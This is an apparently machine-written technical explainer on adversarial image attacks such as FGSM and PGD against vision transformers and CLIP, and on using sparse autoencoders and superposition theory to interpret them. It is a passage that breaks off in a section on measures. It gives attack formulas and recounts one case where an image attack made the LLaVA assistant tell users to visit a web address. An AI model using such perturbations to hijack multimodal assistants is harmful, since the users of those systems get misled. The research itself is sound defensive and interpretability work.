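# How adversarial images appear in the sparse dictionary features of vision and CLIP models

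## Adversarial images, CLIP and sparse dictionaries

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong, though a person would still label it correctly. In images, the change is usually too faint to see. For example, an image classifier may label an altered photograph of a panda "gibbon", even though people still see a panda. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a larger network's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called the dictionary. Researchers train SAEs to find out what a model represents about an input, because many of these directions match things people can name, such as a dog's nose or yellow flowers.

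When an attack makes a model label the panda a gibbon, which entries of the sparse dictionary change? The perturbation itself reveals little because it looks like noise, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) calls such perturbations typically uninterpretable. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, is convenient for studying this question because several groups have already released dictionaries for it.

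### Attacks within a size limit

Write an image $x$ as a long list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and let $f$ be the classifier. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to get $x' = x + \delta$, and must keep $x'$ inside a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) around the original:

$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

The choice of $p$ determines what counts as a small perturbation. With $p = \infty$, the common choice, no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels for each colour channel, so $\varepsilon = 1/255$ lets every value change by one level and $\varepsilon = 4/255$ lets it change by four. With $p = 2$, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so the attacker can change some pixels more by changing others less. Both limits only approximate the condition that a person would still label the image correctly.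 *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) mainly uses $p = \infty$ and notes that the field needs fuller notions of perceptual similarity.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, so that $f(x') \neq f(x)$. A targeted attack succeeds only if $f(x') = t$, where $t$ is a wrong class chosen in advance. A researcher therefore knows which class's features to look for in the dictionary before running a targeted attack, but only after running an untargeted one.

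To find $\delta$, an attacker who knows the model's weights can use the same machinery that trained it. Training lowers a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when a model with weights $\theta$ gives little probability to the label $y$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image tells, for every pixel value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel value by the full budget in the harmful direction, in one step:

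$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also gives a targeted form of FGSM, which takes a gradient descent step on the loss for the desired wrong label $t$, so the gradient term is subtracted instead of added: $x' = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t))$. In the panda example, FGSM made GoogLeNet, a convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the image), classify a panda as a gibbon with $\varepsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

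Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain how such a small change can have a large effect. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average magnitude $m$. Changing every value by $\varepsilon$, with signs that match those of the weights, shifts the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of pixel values, even though no value changes by more than $\varepsilon$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the shift is about $590m$ when $\varepsilon = 1/255$. If the signs are random instead, the changes mostly cancel, and the sum typically shifts by about $1.5m$ when the weights are of roughly equal size.

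Real networks are not linear, and one big step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps:

$$x^{(s+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(s)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(s)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

At each step the attacker computes the gradient at the current image, moves every pixel value by a small amount $\alpha$, and applies the projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$, which moves any value that has changed too much back to the edge of the ball. FGSM is the one-step case. PGD usually starts from a random point in the ball, and the attacker often restarts it several times and keeps the best result.

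Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on individual images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much better solutions. The perturbations, however, were about as far apart as random points in the allowed ball, with angles between them close to 90 degrees. One image therefore has many adversarial versions of nearly equal strength, and findings from a dictionary about one may not apply to the others.

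### How CLIP classifies an image

Most of these dictionaries describe vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into $N = HW/P^2$ square patches of side $P$. A learned matrix maps the pixels of each patch to a vector, and the model adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The resulting vectors are the tokens. The model places one extra token in front of them, the class (CLS) token, which belongs to no patch and whose final state serves as the summary of the whole image.

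The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information between tokens, and a small network processes each token separately. Both add their output to the token's running vector, which interpretability researchers call the residual stream. They usually attach an SAE there. The "Base" size has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and the "Large" size has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. ViT-B/16 is the Base size with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224-by-224-pixel image becomes 196 patch tokens plus one CLS token. Unlike the filters of a convolutional network, attention spans the whole image from the first layer on, so a perturbation in one corner can influence every token early in the network.

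CLIP pairs an image encoder, which can be a ViT or a convolutional network, with a text encoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both on 400 million images with their captions from the internet. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, training raised the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of every image with its own caption and lowered its similarity with all the others. The finished model can classify images without further training. One writes a caption for each candidate class, "A photo of a panda", "A photo of a gibbon" and so on, and CLIP's answer is the class whose caption vector makes the smallest angle with the image vector:

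$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_i \; \cos\big(\phi(x), \psi(t_i)\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is the image encoder, $\psi$ the text encoder and $t_i$ the caption for class $i$. The best CLIP model of 2021 reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1,000 object classes, without using any of its labelled training images. Since the captions stay fixed, their vectors act as the weights of a linear classifier on top of the image encoder, and the attacks above apply unchanged. A targeted attack turns the image vector towards the vector of a chosen wrong caption, while an untargeted attack turns it away from that of the right caption until a wrong one is closer.

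*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) reports that ten steps of untargeted PGD with a budget of 1/255 reduced the original CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy from 59.69% to 1.15%. Random noise with four times that budget left accuracy at 59.34%. The damage therefore depends far more on the perturbation's direction than on its size, which makes random noise of equal strength a natural control for any claim about what an attack changes inside the model.

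A successful attack can also affect more than classification, because many larger systems use CLIP's image encoder as a frozen component. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) shows a targeted attack at 4/255 on LLaVA, a chatbot that uses CLIP to process images. The attack changed LLaVA's response to a photograph from a description of a busy city street to an instruction to visit a web address.

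The effect of an adversarial attack on CLIP depends on how the caption is worded. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used PGD to minimise an image's similarity to a single caption, such as "A photo of a ...", for six animal classes from ImageNet. Every attack lowered that similarity. But only 64.8% of the attacks lowered the score when the same images were compared with richer descriptions written by a language model, and only 28.6% did under a method that also compares separate crops of the image. Some attacked images matched their true class better than before. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such attacks often overfit to a phrasing without reducing the image's match to the class itself. This is a first reason to doubt that an attack on CLIP must work by putting the concept of the target class into the image vector.

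### What a sparse autoencoder does

A single number in a 768-number activation vector seldom has a clear meaning of its own, since it tends to respond to several unrelated things. An SAE looks for better units. Stevens and colleagues give the usual form. For an activation vector $v$ with $d$ entries, taken from one token at one layer, the encoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(v - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

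and the decoder rebuilds the vector from the result:

$$\hat{v} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $z$ is much longer than $v$, often 32 or 64 times. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and in a good SAE most of $z$ is zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and to each latent belongs one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, a fixed direction in the space of activations. The activation of a latent is the amount of its direction that goes into the sum. Training minimises

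$$\|v - \hat{v}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where the first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second, the sum of all latent activations times a constant $\lambda$, penalises using many latents. The number of latents active on an input is called L0.

The penalty in the second term also shrinks every activation towards zero. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues replaced it with TopK, a rule that keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets all others to zero, so the designer chooses L0 directly. This matters for studying attacks because an attack can raise the L0 of a ReLU dictionary, but in a TopK dictionary with $k = 64$ it can only swap some latents for others or change their strengths.

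Training produces directions without names. To name one, researchers run a large set of images through the model, collect those that activate the latent most, and look for what they have in common. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, add a numerical check called label entropy. They add up a latent's activation over its top images separately for each class, turn the sums into shares $p_c$, and compute

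$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

If all top images carry the same label, $H$ is zero, and the latent probably represents that class. If ten classes share the activation equally, $H$ is about 2.3. Lim and colleagues found that interpretable latents with high entropy tend to represent a style found across classes. Many other high-entropy latents have no discernible meaning, especially those that fire rarely and weakly. Some interpretable latents respond to writing, such as one that activates on the word "MILK".

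A target-class latent is one that, on clean images, responds mainly to the class the attack is aiming for. An incidental latent is one that the attack changes even though it is unrelated to both the true class and the target class.

A latent's name depends on the images used to choose it. Stevens and colleagues searched a dictionary for DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without captions, and found a latent that responded to pictures of Brazil. The ImageNet images that activated it most strongly were of lamps. Adversarial examples are even further from the images used to name a latent, so when a "gibbon" latent activates on an attacked panda, the activation may reflect an inaccurate name as well as the effect of the attack.

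### How SAEs came to vision models

Makhzani and Frey applied autoencoders with a top-$k$ rule to image representations in 2013. The current work on sparse codes began with language models a decade later and extended to CLIP in 2024. That year, as Lim and colleagues recount, Hugo Fry and Gytis Daujotas extracted interpretable concepts from CLIP's image encoder, and Rao and colleagues used CLIP's text encoder to name the latents they had found.

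PatchSAE, a later open dictionary by Lim and colleagues, covers the patch tokens as well as the CLS token of CLIP ViT-B/16 at layer 11 of 12, with 49,152 latents. Because it works patch by patch, it can show where in the image a latent is active. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) released more than 80 SAEs, also with 49,152 latents each, for every layer of the Base-size CLIP and of DINO, which was trained without captions. The CLIP dictionaries come in ReLU and TopK versions. A dictionary for a late layer cannot show what an attack does in an early one, so covering all layers matters for studying attacks.

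In the Prisma dictionaries for CLIP ViT-B/32, Joseph and colleagues found more than 500 active latents per patch, around 1% of the dictionary. Language-model SAEs typically need only a few dozen per token for comparable reconstruction quality; the paper cites 12 to 74 for the small GPT-2. The TopK versions with $k$ of 64 and 128 still mixed unrelated concepts in single latents, which suggests that these values are too low for images. It is unsettled why vision needs so many latents, but the paper's proposed explanations include denser information in images and training methods borrowed from language. Because a clean photograph already activates hundreds of latents in each patch, the effect of an attack has to be distinguished from that normal activity.

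### Three candidate answers

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be at right angles. Activating one feature then causes some false activation in others, which is called interference. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that attacks can exploit this interference.

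A non-robust feature is a pattern that predicts the label on clean data but that a small perturbation can reverse. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to these features. If they are right, the model's errors are responses to real patterns in the data.

Suppose a targeted attack makes CLIP classify a panda as a gibbon, and a researcher compares the latents before and after the attack. On one view, the attack creates false evidence for the target class. If so, a few gibbon latents should rise strongly, much as they would for a real photograph of a gibbon. These latents should have low label entropy and gibbons among their top images.

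Superposition suggests an alternative in which many incidental latents each shift a little, in a combination that no natural image produces, and these shifts add up to the wrong answer. No single latent would explain the error, and the list of changed latents would not resemble the latents active for a panda or a gibbon.

These two accounts differ in how they divide up the same total. Near the end of the network, and leaving aside reconstruction error and the remaining processing, the change in CLIP's similarity to the gibbon caption is roughly

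$$\Delta s \approx \sum_j \Delta z_j \,(w_j \cdot g)$$

where $\Delta z_j$ is the change in latent $j$, $w_j$ its direction and $g$ the direction that raises the similarity. One latent that rises by 1 and has an overlap of 0.5 with $g$ contributes 0.5. So do 500 latents that rise by 0.05 each with an overlap of 0.02. CLIP's output is the same in both cases, and only the dictionary can tell them apart.

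A third possibility is that attacks work mainly through textures and other low-level patterns. A perturbation is a fine-grained pattern of pixel changes. A texture that correlates with gibbons in the training data, but that a person wouldn't recognize as "gibbon", would fit the description of a non-robust feature. If attacks work this way, the clearest changes should appear in early layers, in latents whose top images come from many classes but share a surface pattern.

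An adversarial image may affect dictionary features differently at different layers. The perturbation is a change to pixels, so early layers may represent it as texture. In the middle layers, the change could spread over many incidental latents before it becomes recognisable. By the last layer, a successful targeted attack must have turned the image vector towards the gibbon caption, whether through a few latents or hundreds. A result from one layer is therefore weak evidence about another, and two studies that attach their dictionaries at different depths can report opposite findings and both be right.

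## How overlapping feature directions give a small perturbation its leverage

Suppose a layer has a single dimension for two features, fur and wheels, which seldom occur in the same image. The network can store fur as a positive number and wheels as a negative one. A ReLU readout, which keeps only positive values, then recovers fur, and one that flips the sign first recovers wheels. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that this kind of readout recovers both features almost perfectly as they become rarer, while any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. On an image with both fur and wheels, the two numbers cancel and the readout fails. Training hardly penalises this failure because few training images contain both features, but an attacker can look for combinations that natural images lack.

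### How small overlaps add up

Real layers have hundreds of dimensions, so two features rarely need to share one outright. Their directions can overlap just a little. Write the layer's activation vector $h$ as a sum of feature directions $v_j$, each of length 1 and scaled by the feature's activation $a_j$:

$$h = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

To read feature $i$, the next layer can take the dot product of $h$ with $v_i$:

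$$v_i \cdot h = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The first term is the feature's own activation, and the sum is the interference. The interference would be zero if all the directions were at right angles.

If a feature overlaps with 400 others by 0.05 each, with mixed signs, a natural image activates perhaps ten of the 400 at full strength. Their contributions to the feature's readout partly cancel and typically leave about 0.16, which a small negative bias followed by a ReLU can remove. An attacker can shift all 400 by 0.05, upwards where the overlap is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each shift adds 0.0025 to the readout, so together they add 1.0, as much as if the feature itself were fully active. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to pixels.

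How much the attacker gains depends on how one measures the budget. If no feature may move by more than 0.05, raising the feature directly adds 0.05 to its readout, and using all the others as well adds 1.05, or 21 times as much. If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, the gain is smaller, because 400 shifts of 0.05 have a combined length of 1.0. The best plan is then to move every feature in proportion to its overlap with the one under attack, which gives

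$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \Delta(v_i \cdot h) = \varepsilon \sqrt{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} (v_i \cdot v_j)^2}$$

In the example, the square root is about 1.41. For $n$ unit directions in $m$ dimensions, the quantity under the root averages at least $n/m$, however the network arranges them. For example, five features in two dimensions can form a regular pentagon. Each has an overlap of 0.31 with two others and −0.81 with the other two, so the quantity under the root is exactly 2.5. The number of features per dimension therefore sets a lower bound on how much leverage the average feature gives an attacker, at least before any ReLU is applied.

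The best attack in this calculation shifts every feature that overlaps with the one under attack, whatever those features mean, so superposition predicts many weak changes in incidental features. In an image model, the attacker controls only the pixels and must find a pixel pattern that produces these shifts. But Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that false activations in one layer become inputs to the next, where the attacker can exploit overlaps again, so the errors accumulate with depth. They also point out that the mathematics of recovering sparse signals guarantees success only with high probability on random inputs, which leaves out inputs chosen to make recovery fail.

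### Superposition and robustness in toy models

Nobody knows the true features of a large network, so researchers have tested the argument on toy models, small networks with synthetic features that they define themselves. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to compress $n$ features into $m$ dimensions and then reconstruct them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

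Each entry of $x$ is one feature. It is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$, so $W^\top W$ contains the overlap between every pair of feature directions.

With two dimensions for five features of differing importance, the network stored more features when they were sparser. When all features were always active, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two opposite pairs, like fur and wheels above. At 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

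Elhage and colleagues then attacked such networks with perturbations of up to a tenth of the average input's length. Gradient attacks worked badly on very sparse data because the ReLU outputs were zero about 99% of the time and gave no gradient. The researchers therefore calculated the best attack on each feature directly, by scaling its row of $W^\top W$ to the maximum length allowed, and kept the most harmful one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Still, they hesitated to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, since other theories explain them without it.

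An attack built from the overlaps is bound to do better as the overlaps grow, so the result needed a check with an ordinary attack, which Gorton and Lewis provided. They trained 30 models to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions, varied the share of active features from 100% to 10% across the models, and attacked each model with a single gradient step after adding a little noise. Vulnerability again rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a marked dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip, but a plausible reason is that a feature in an opposite pair overlaps with only one other, so an attacker has few overlaps to combine.

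In this experiment, sparsity changes the data as well as the geometry. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser inputs should make a network harder to attack, because fewer ReLUs are active, so this side effect would hide the trend rather than create it. Their second experiment avoids much of the problem by keeping the data distribution fixed and changing the training. They used adversarial training, retraining the toy models with half of the loss on clean inputs and half on attacked ones. At a given sparsity, the retrained models were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension.

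In one closely examined pair of models, the average overlap between different features was about twice as large in the ordinary model as in the robust one. Attacked inputs activated many interfering features in the ordinary model but few in the robust one, much like clean inputs. Robust models were also often harder to attack than their number of features per dimension would suggest, so the arrangement of the feature directions must matter as well as their number.

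Elhage and colleagues had also tried adversarial training, with a weaker result. The training reduced superposition but eliminated it only when the attacks were 80% of the input's length, which is far too large to count as a small perturbation.

Adversarial training may reduce superposition by leading networks to drop features. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions and found that adversarially trained networks drop more features than ordinary ones. In a further test, Elimadi multiplied 30 features by 6.0 and the other 70 by 0.2, treating the weak ones as a stand-in for non-robust features. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels, while the ordinary network dropped none at the two highest levels. The design partly explains this clean split, because the strong features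 are 30 times as large as the weak ones and count about 900 times as much in a squared error, so dropping the weak ones adds relatively little error. Elimadi also chose the range of sparsity in which the two kinds of training differ consistently.

Larger networks do not always follow the toy pattern. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated superposition with SAEs. They computed each latent's share $p_i$ of the total activation over many inputs and turned the shares into an effective number of features:

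$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

If 50 latents share the activation equally, $F$ is 50. Rarely used latents add little to $F$. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. In toy models, this measure correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed from the weights.

Bereska and colleagues then trained networks against PGD attacks. The effective number of features rose on two-class problems, sometimes doubling, but fell by as much as 60% on ten-class problems. Small networks lost features, while large ones gained them. In a ResNet-18 (an 18-layer convolutional network) on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while late layers gained up to four times as many.

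These results contradict the idea that robustness always requires less superposition. They are weaker evidence against the interference argument, because $F$ measures how evenly activation spreads over latents, not how much their directions overlap. A network could gain features and still arrange them so that an attacker can exploit them less. The toy models, with five features per dimension, also resemble the networks with little room for features in which Bereska and colleagues found a reduction too.

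### Predicting an attack from the geometry

The toy networks so far reconstruct their inputs. Stevinson and colleagues studied a classifier, in a paper that first appeared in October 2025 as *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*. The input consists of $k$ groups of numbers, one per class, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. A linear encoder compresses the input to $m$ dimensions, fewer than there are classes, and a linear decoder computes a score, or logit, for each class. Because the sums determine the correct class, the researchers can verify that an attack has changed the prediction without changing the true class.

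In one example with seven classes in two dimensions, an attack changed the classification from class 2 to class 6. The geometry of the classes predicts the changes the attack made to the inputs, even though they looked arbitrary and did not simply raise the inputs for class 6.

Let $v_i$ be the encoder's direction for input $i$ and $u_c$ the vector with which the decoder reads class $c$, so that the logit is $z_c = u_c \cdot h$. To move an input from class $a$ to class $b$, an attacker needs to raise the margin $z_b - z_a$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes $h$ by $\sum_i \delta_i v_i$, and the margin therefore changes by

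$$\Delta(z_b - z_a) = \sum_i \delta_i\, g_i, \qquad g_i = v_i \cdot (u_b - u_a)$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most $\|\delta\|_2\,\|g\|_2$, and it reaches that maximum only when $\delta$ points in the same direction as $g$. With a budget of $\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon$, the best perturbation is

$$\delta^{*} = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

By the paper's Proposition 1, the best attack changes each input in proportion to $v_i \cdot (u_b - u_a)$, where $v_i$ is the input's direction and $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the vectors that read classes $a$ and $b$. In the trained networks, all the inputs of a class had nearly the same direction, close to the vector that reads that class. When $h$ moves along $u_b - u_a$, the logit $z_c$ of a third class changes in proportion to $u_c \cdot (u_b - u_a)$, so the best attack leaves it unchanged only if class $c$ overlaps equally with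 $a$ and $b$.

Stevinson and colleagues illustrate this with two models that each store three classes in a plane. Both put class 1 at $(1, 0)$ and class 2 at $(0, 1)$. Model A puts class 3 at $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, between the other two, while model B puts it at $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. For an attack from class 1 to class 2, the difference $u_2 - u_1$ is $(-1, 1)$ in both models. If each class has one input, the dot products give the following attacks before scaling to the budget:

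| | Class 1 input | Class 2 input | Class 3 input | Margin gained per unit of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −1 | +1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Model B | −1 | +1 | −1.41 | 2.00 |

Models A and B both have rank 2 and use the same plane, but the same attack budget moves the margin 41% further in model B. The attack leaves class 3 unchanged in model A but changes it more than any other class in model B, even though class 3 is neither the true class nor the target. The number of dimensions a representation occupies therefore cannot by itself explain the difference in vulnerability.

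The proposition covers only a pair of classes, but a targeted attack has to raise the target class's logit above that of every other class. In Model A, for example, an input that starts at $(1, 0)$ and moves towards class 2 reaches a tie between classes 1 and 2 at $(0.5, 0.5)$, where both logits are 0.5. The logit for class 3 is 0.71 at that point, so the model predicts class 3.

To test the prediction, Stevinson and colleagues trained five networks at each of several sizes and ran 1,000 PGD attacks on each network. The cosine similarity between PGD's perturbations and the predicted ones was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random perturbations of the same length, it was 0.00.

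Close agreement is expected in a linear network, because $g$ is the gradient of the margin and PGD follows gradients. The formula also holds when no directions overlap, although the perturbation it predicts then changes only the inputs for the two classes involved. Shi and colleagues therefore caution in their survey that the formula alone does not establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability. Two further tests strengthen the evidence somewhat. Adding a ReLU to the decoder left the similarity at 0.96 and 0.92 for the two larger sizes. Attacks that do not use the network's gradients also resembled the prediction, though less closely. One that estimates gradients from small trial changes scored 0.86 and 0.79, and one based on random search scored 0.55 on the largest size.

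Stronger support comes from experiments that change the amount of overlap. When the researchers forced one class to stay at right angles to all the others, attacks between the remaining classes left its inputs unchanged. They also varied the number of classes per dimension and measured robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack:

| Network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
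|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The 2025 version of the paper reports that 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples with one class per dimension, because every perturbation that changed the prediction also changed the correct answer. Robust accuracy falls steeply along each row of the table as classes are added, but adding classes also gives an attack more wrong answers to reach, and the table does not separate this effect from that of overlap. With two or more classes per dimension, wider networks are more robust than narrower ones at the same ratio.

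### Why an attack can transfer between networks

An attack made for one network often fools another that someone trained separately. Proposition 1 suggests when this should happen. Suppose the directions in a second network are those of the first after a rotation $Q$. Rotations preserve dot products, so

$$(Qv_i) \cdot (Qu_b - Qu_a) = v_i \cdot (u_b - u_a)$$

and the best attack is the same for both. The two networks need not store any class in the same place, as long as the angles between classes agree.

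Correlations in the training data can lead networks trained from different random starts to arrange their features similarly. Training tends to place features that often occur together where they interfere least, which leaves fewer good arrangements. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starts on three kinds of data and compared the angles between their features. With six classes in two dimensions, the angles correlated across networks at 0.18 when the features were independent, at 0.47 when they came in correlated pairs, and at 0.92 when a single cyclic pattern linked all the classes.

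As this similarity increased, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98%. In the 2025 version, which has seven classes in two dimensions, the transfer rate was 18% for independent features, 32% for pairs and 94% for the cyclic pattern. Shared geometry is therefore a credible cause of transfer in the toy setting. Networks with equal amounts of superposition can also have quite different weaknesses, so an attack may change different incidental features in one model than in another.

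### The test on image classifiers

To test the idea on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues gave a 12-layer ViT a narrow output head, in which a linear encoder compresses the image summary to $m$ dimensions and a linear decoder computes the class logits from them. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so their directions must overlap heavily when $m = 2$, but each class can have its own dimension when $m = 10$.

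In one of their examples, an attack that turns a truck into a car also moves horse and ship, two classes that are neither the right answer nor the target. To measure how regular such side effects are, the researchers computed two profiles with one number per class. One describes the attack as it appears in the narrow layer and the other describes the perturbation of the image. They then correlated the profiles, leaving out the true class and the target. They did the same for a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and for an MLP-Mixer, which processes patches without attention:

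| Dimensions in the head | ViT | ResNet-50 | MLP-Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

The ViT figures are for a budget of 2/255. At 8/255 the correlation falls less, from 0.78 to 0.30. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation at a budget of 2/255 falls from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. The ResNet-50 results are especially useful because the narrow head changes the pattern of the attack with little loss of accuracy. ResNet-50's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images is 97.2% with ten dimensions and 94.5% with two, whereas the ViT's drops from 89.1% to 57.6%.

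The evidence that overlap in the head also makes the image classifier vulnerable is much weaker. Under attack at 2/255, the ViT classified 11.5% of images correctly with the two-dimensional head and 13.8% with the ten-dimensional one. Giving the classes enough room to avoid overlap therefore added almost no robustness. As a share of clean accuracy, the two-dimensional head did slightly better, retaining 20% compared with 15%.

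Stevinson and colleagues read these numbers differently, concluding that the vulnerability does not come from a general loss of capacity. As the head narrowed, accuracy on images with blur, noise and similar damage fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, following clean accuracy, while accuracy under attack stayed low throughout. Their conclusion seems right, but the same results imply that most of the vulnerability arises before the head. Overlapping features in earlier layers could be responsible, though an experiment on the head cannot show that.

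The 2025 version used a different design and reached a more favourable result. It trained a smaller ViT first, froze it and then added the narrow head. As the head narrowed, robust accuracy fell as a share of clean accuracy, and more attacks transferred between networks. The attacked images also shifted the logits of the original ViT, without the narrow head, in a similar pattern, but not far enough to change its answer. In this experiment, the compression seems to have amplified a weakness the network already had.

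The regular geometry also depends on the network making mistakes. CIFAR-10 networks from different random starts placed the classes in similar arrangements, with cat near dog, because they confused the same pairs. A ViT trained extensively on ImageNet and then fine-tuned reached close to 100% accuracy. Its classes were about equally spaced, in an order that varied between runs. So for accurate classifiers, overlap in the head is a poor explanation of why attacks transfer.

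The effect is weak in all three architectures when the head is as wide as the number of classes, but strong weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, brings it back without a narrow layer. CLIP's output space is crowded by its ordinary design, because its Base-size models compare images with captions in 512 dimensions, too few for the 1,000 ImageNet captions to all be at right angles to one another. Stevinson and colleagues did not run the head experiment on CLIP.

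Their toy classifier shows that superposition can be enough to make a network vulnerable, but the 2025 version also includes a vulnerable network without superposition. This small network learned to add two integers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. It represented the integers as sines and cosines at a few frequencies, along directions at right angles to each other. PGD still fooled it, with perturbations made of waves at those same frequencies. For the sum 0 + 0, the researchers built a working attack by hand from the frequencies alone, with a length of 0.22, compared with 0.17 for PGD. The setting is far from photographs, since each integer enters as a row of zeros with a single 1 and the attack produces inputs that never occur in training. The example still shows that a network can be fragile because of the calculation it performs, without interference between features.

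The image experiments also use the directions of known classes in an output head, not features recovered from the middle of a network. SAE latents could behave differently, because the derivation above applies to linear readouts, which even slight overlaps affect. An SAE's ReLU or TopK rule tends to remove small amounts of interference, so an attack could shift hundreds of underlying features while most of the corresponding latents stay at zero.

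## How an attacked image is read through a dictionary

To measure what an attack changes, a researcher compares three versions of one picture: the clean image, the attacked image and a noisy copy with random pixel changes as large as the attack's. The vision model processes all three, and the researcher records the activation vector of the same token at the same layer. The same SAE then encodes each vector. The difference between the attacked and clean latents shows how the attack changed each dictionary feature, and the difference between the noisy and clean latents shows how much change to expect from random noise.

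An attack usually moves the activation vector much further than noise of equal strength in pixels does. It may change more latents for that reason alone. A second noisy copy of the image, with enough noise to move the vector as far as the attack does, would test this.

In an appendix they describe as preliminary, Stevinson and colleagues followed the basic procedure. They used a CLIP ViT-B/32 that classifies about 70% of ImageNet images correctly without further training, and read its activations with the Prisma dictionaries. Their 10,000 pairs of clean and attacked images all come from successful attacks at $\varepsilon = 0.02$ (about 5/255). They also used noisy copies but do not state the noise strength. Failed attacks would have been another useful comparison, since a latent that changes as much when the attack fails is unlikely to explain the error.

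### The measures

A latent is active if its activation exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Let $A$ be the set of active latents on the clean image and $A'$ the set on the attacked image. The L0 ratio, $|A'|/|A|$, is the number of active latents after the attack divided by the number before.

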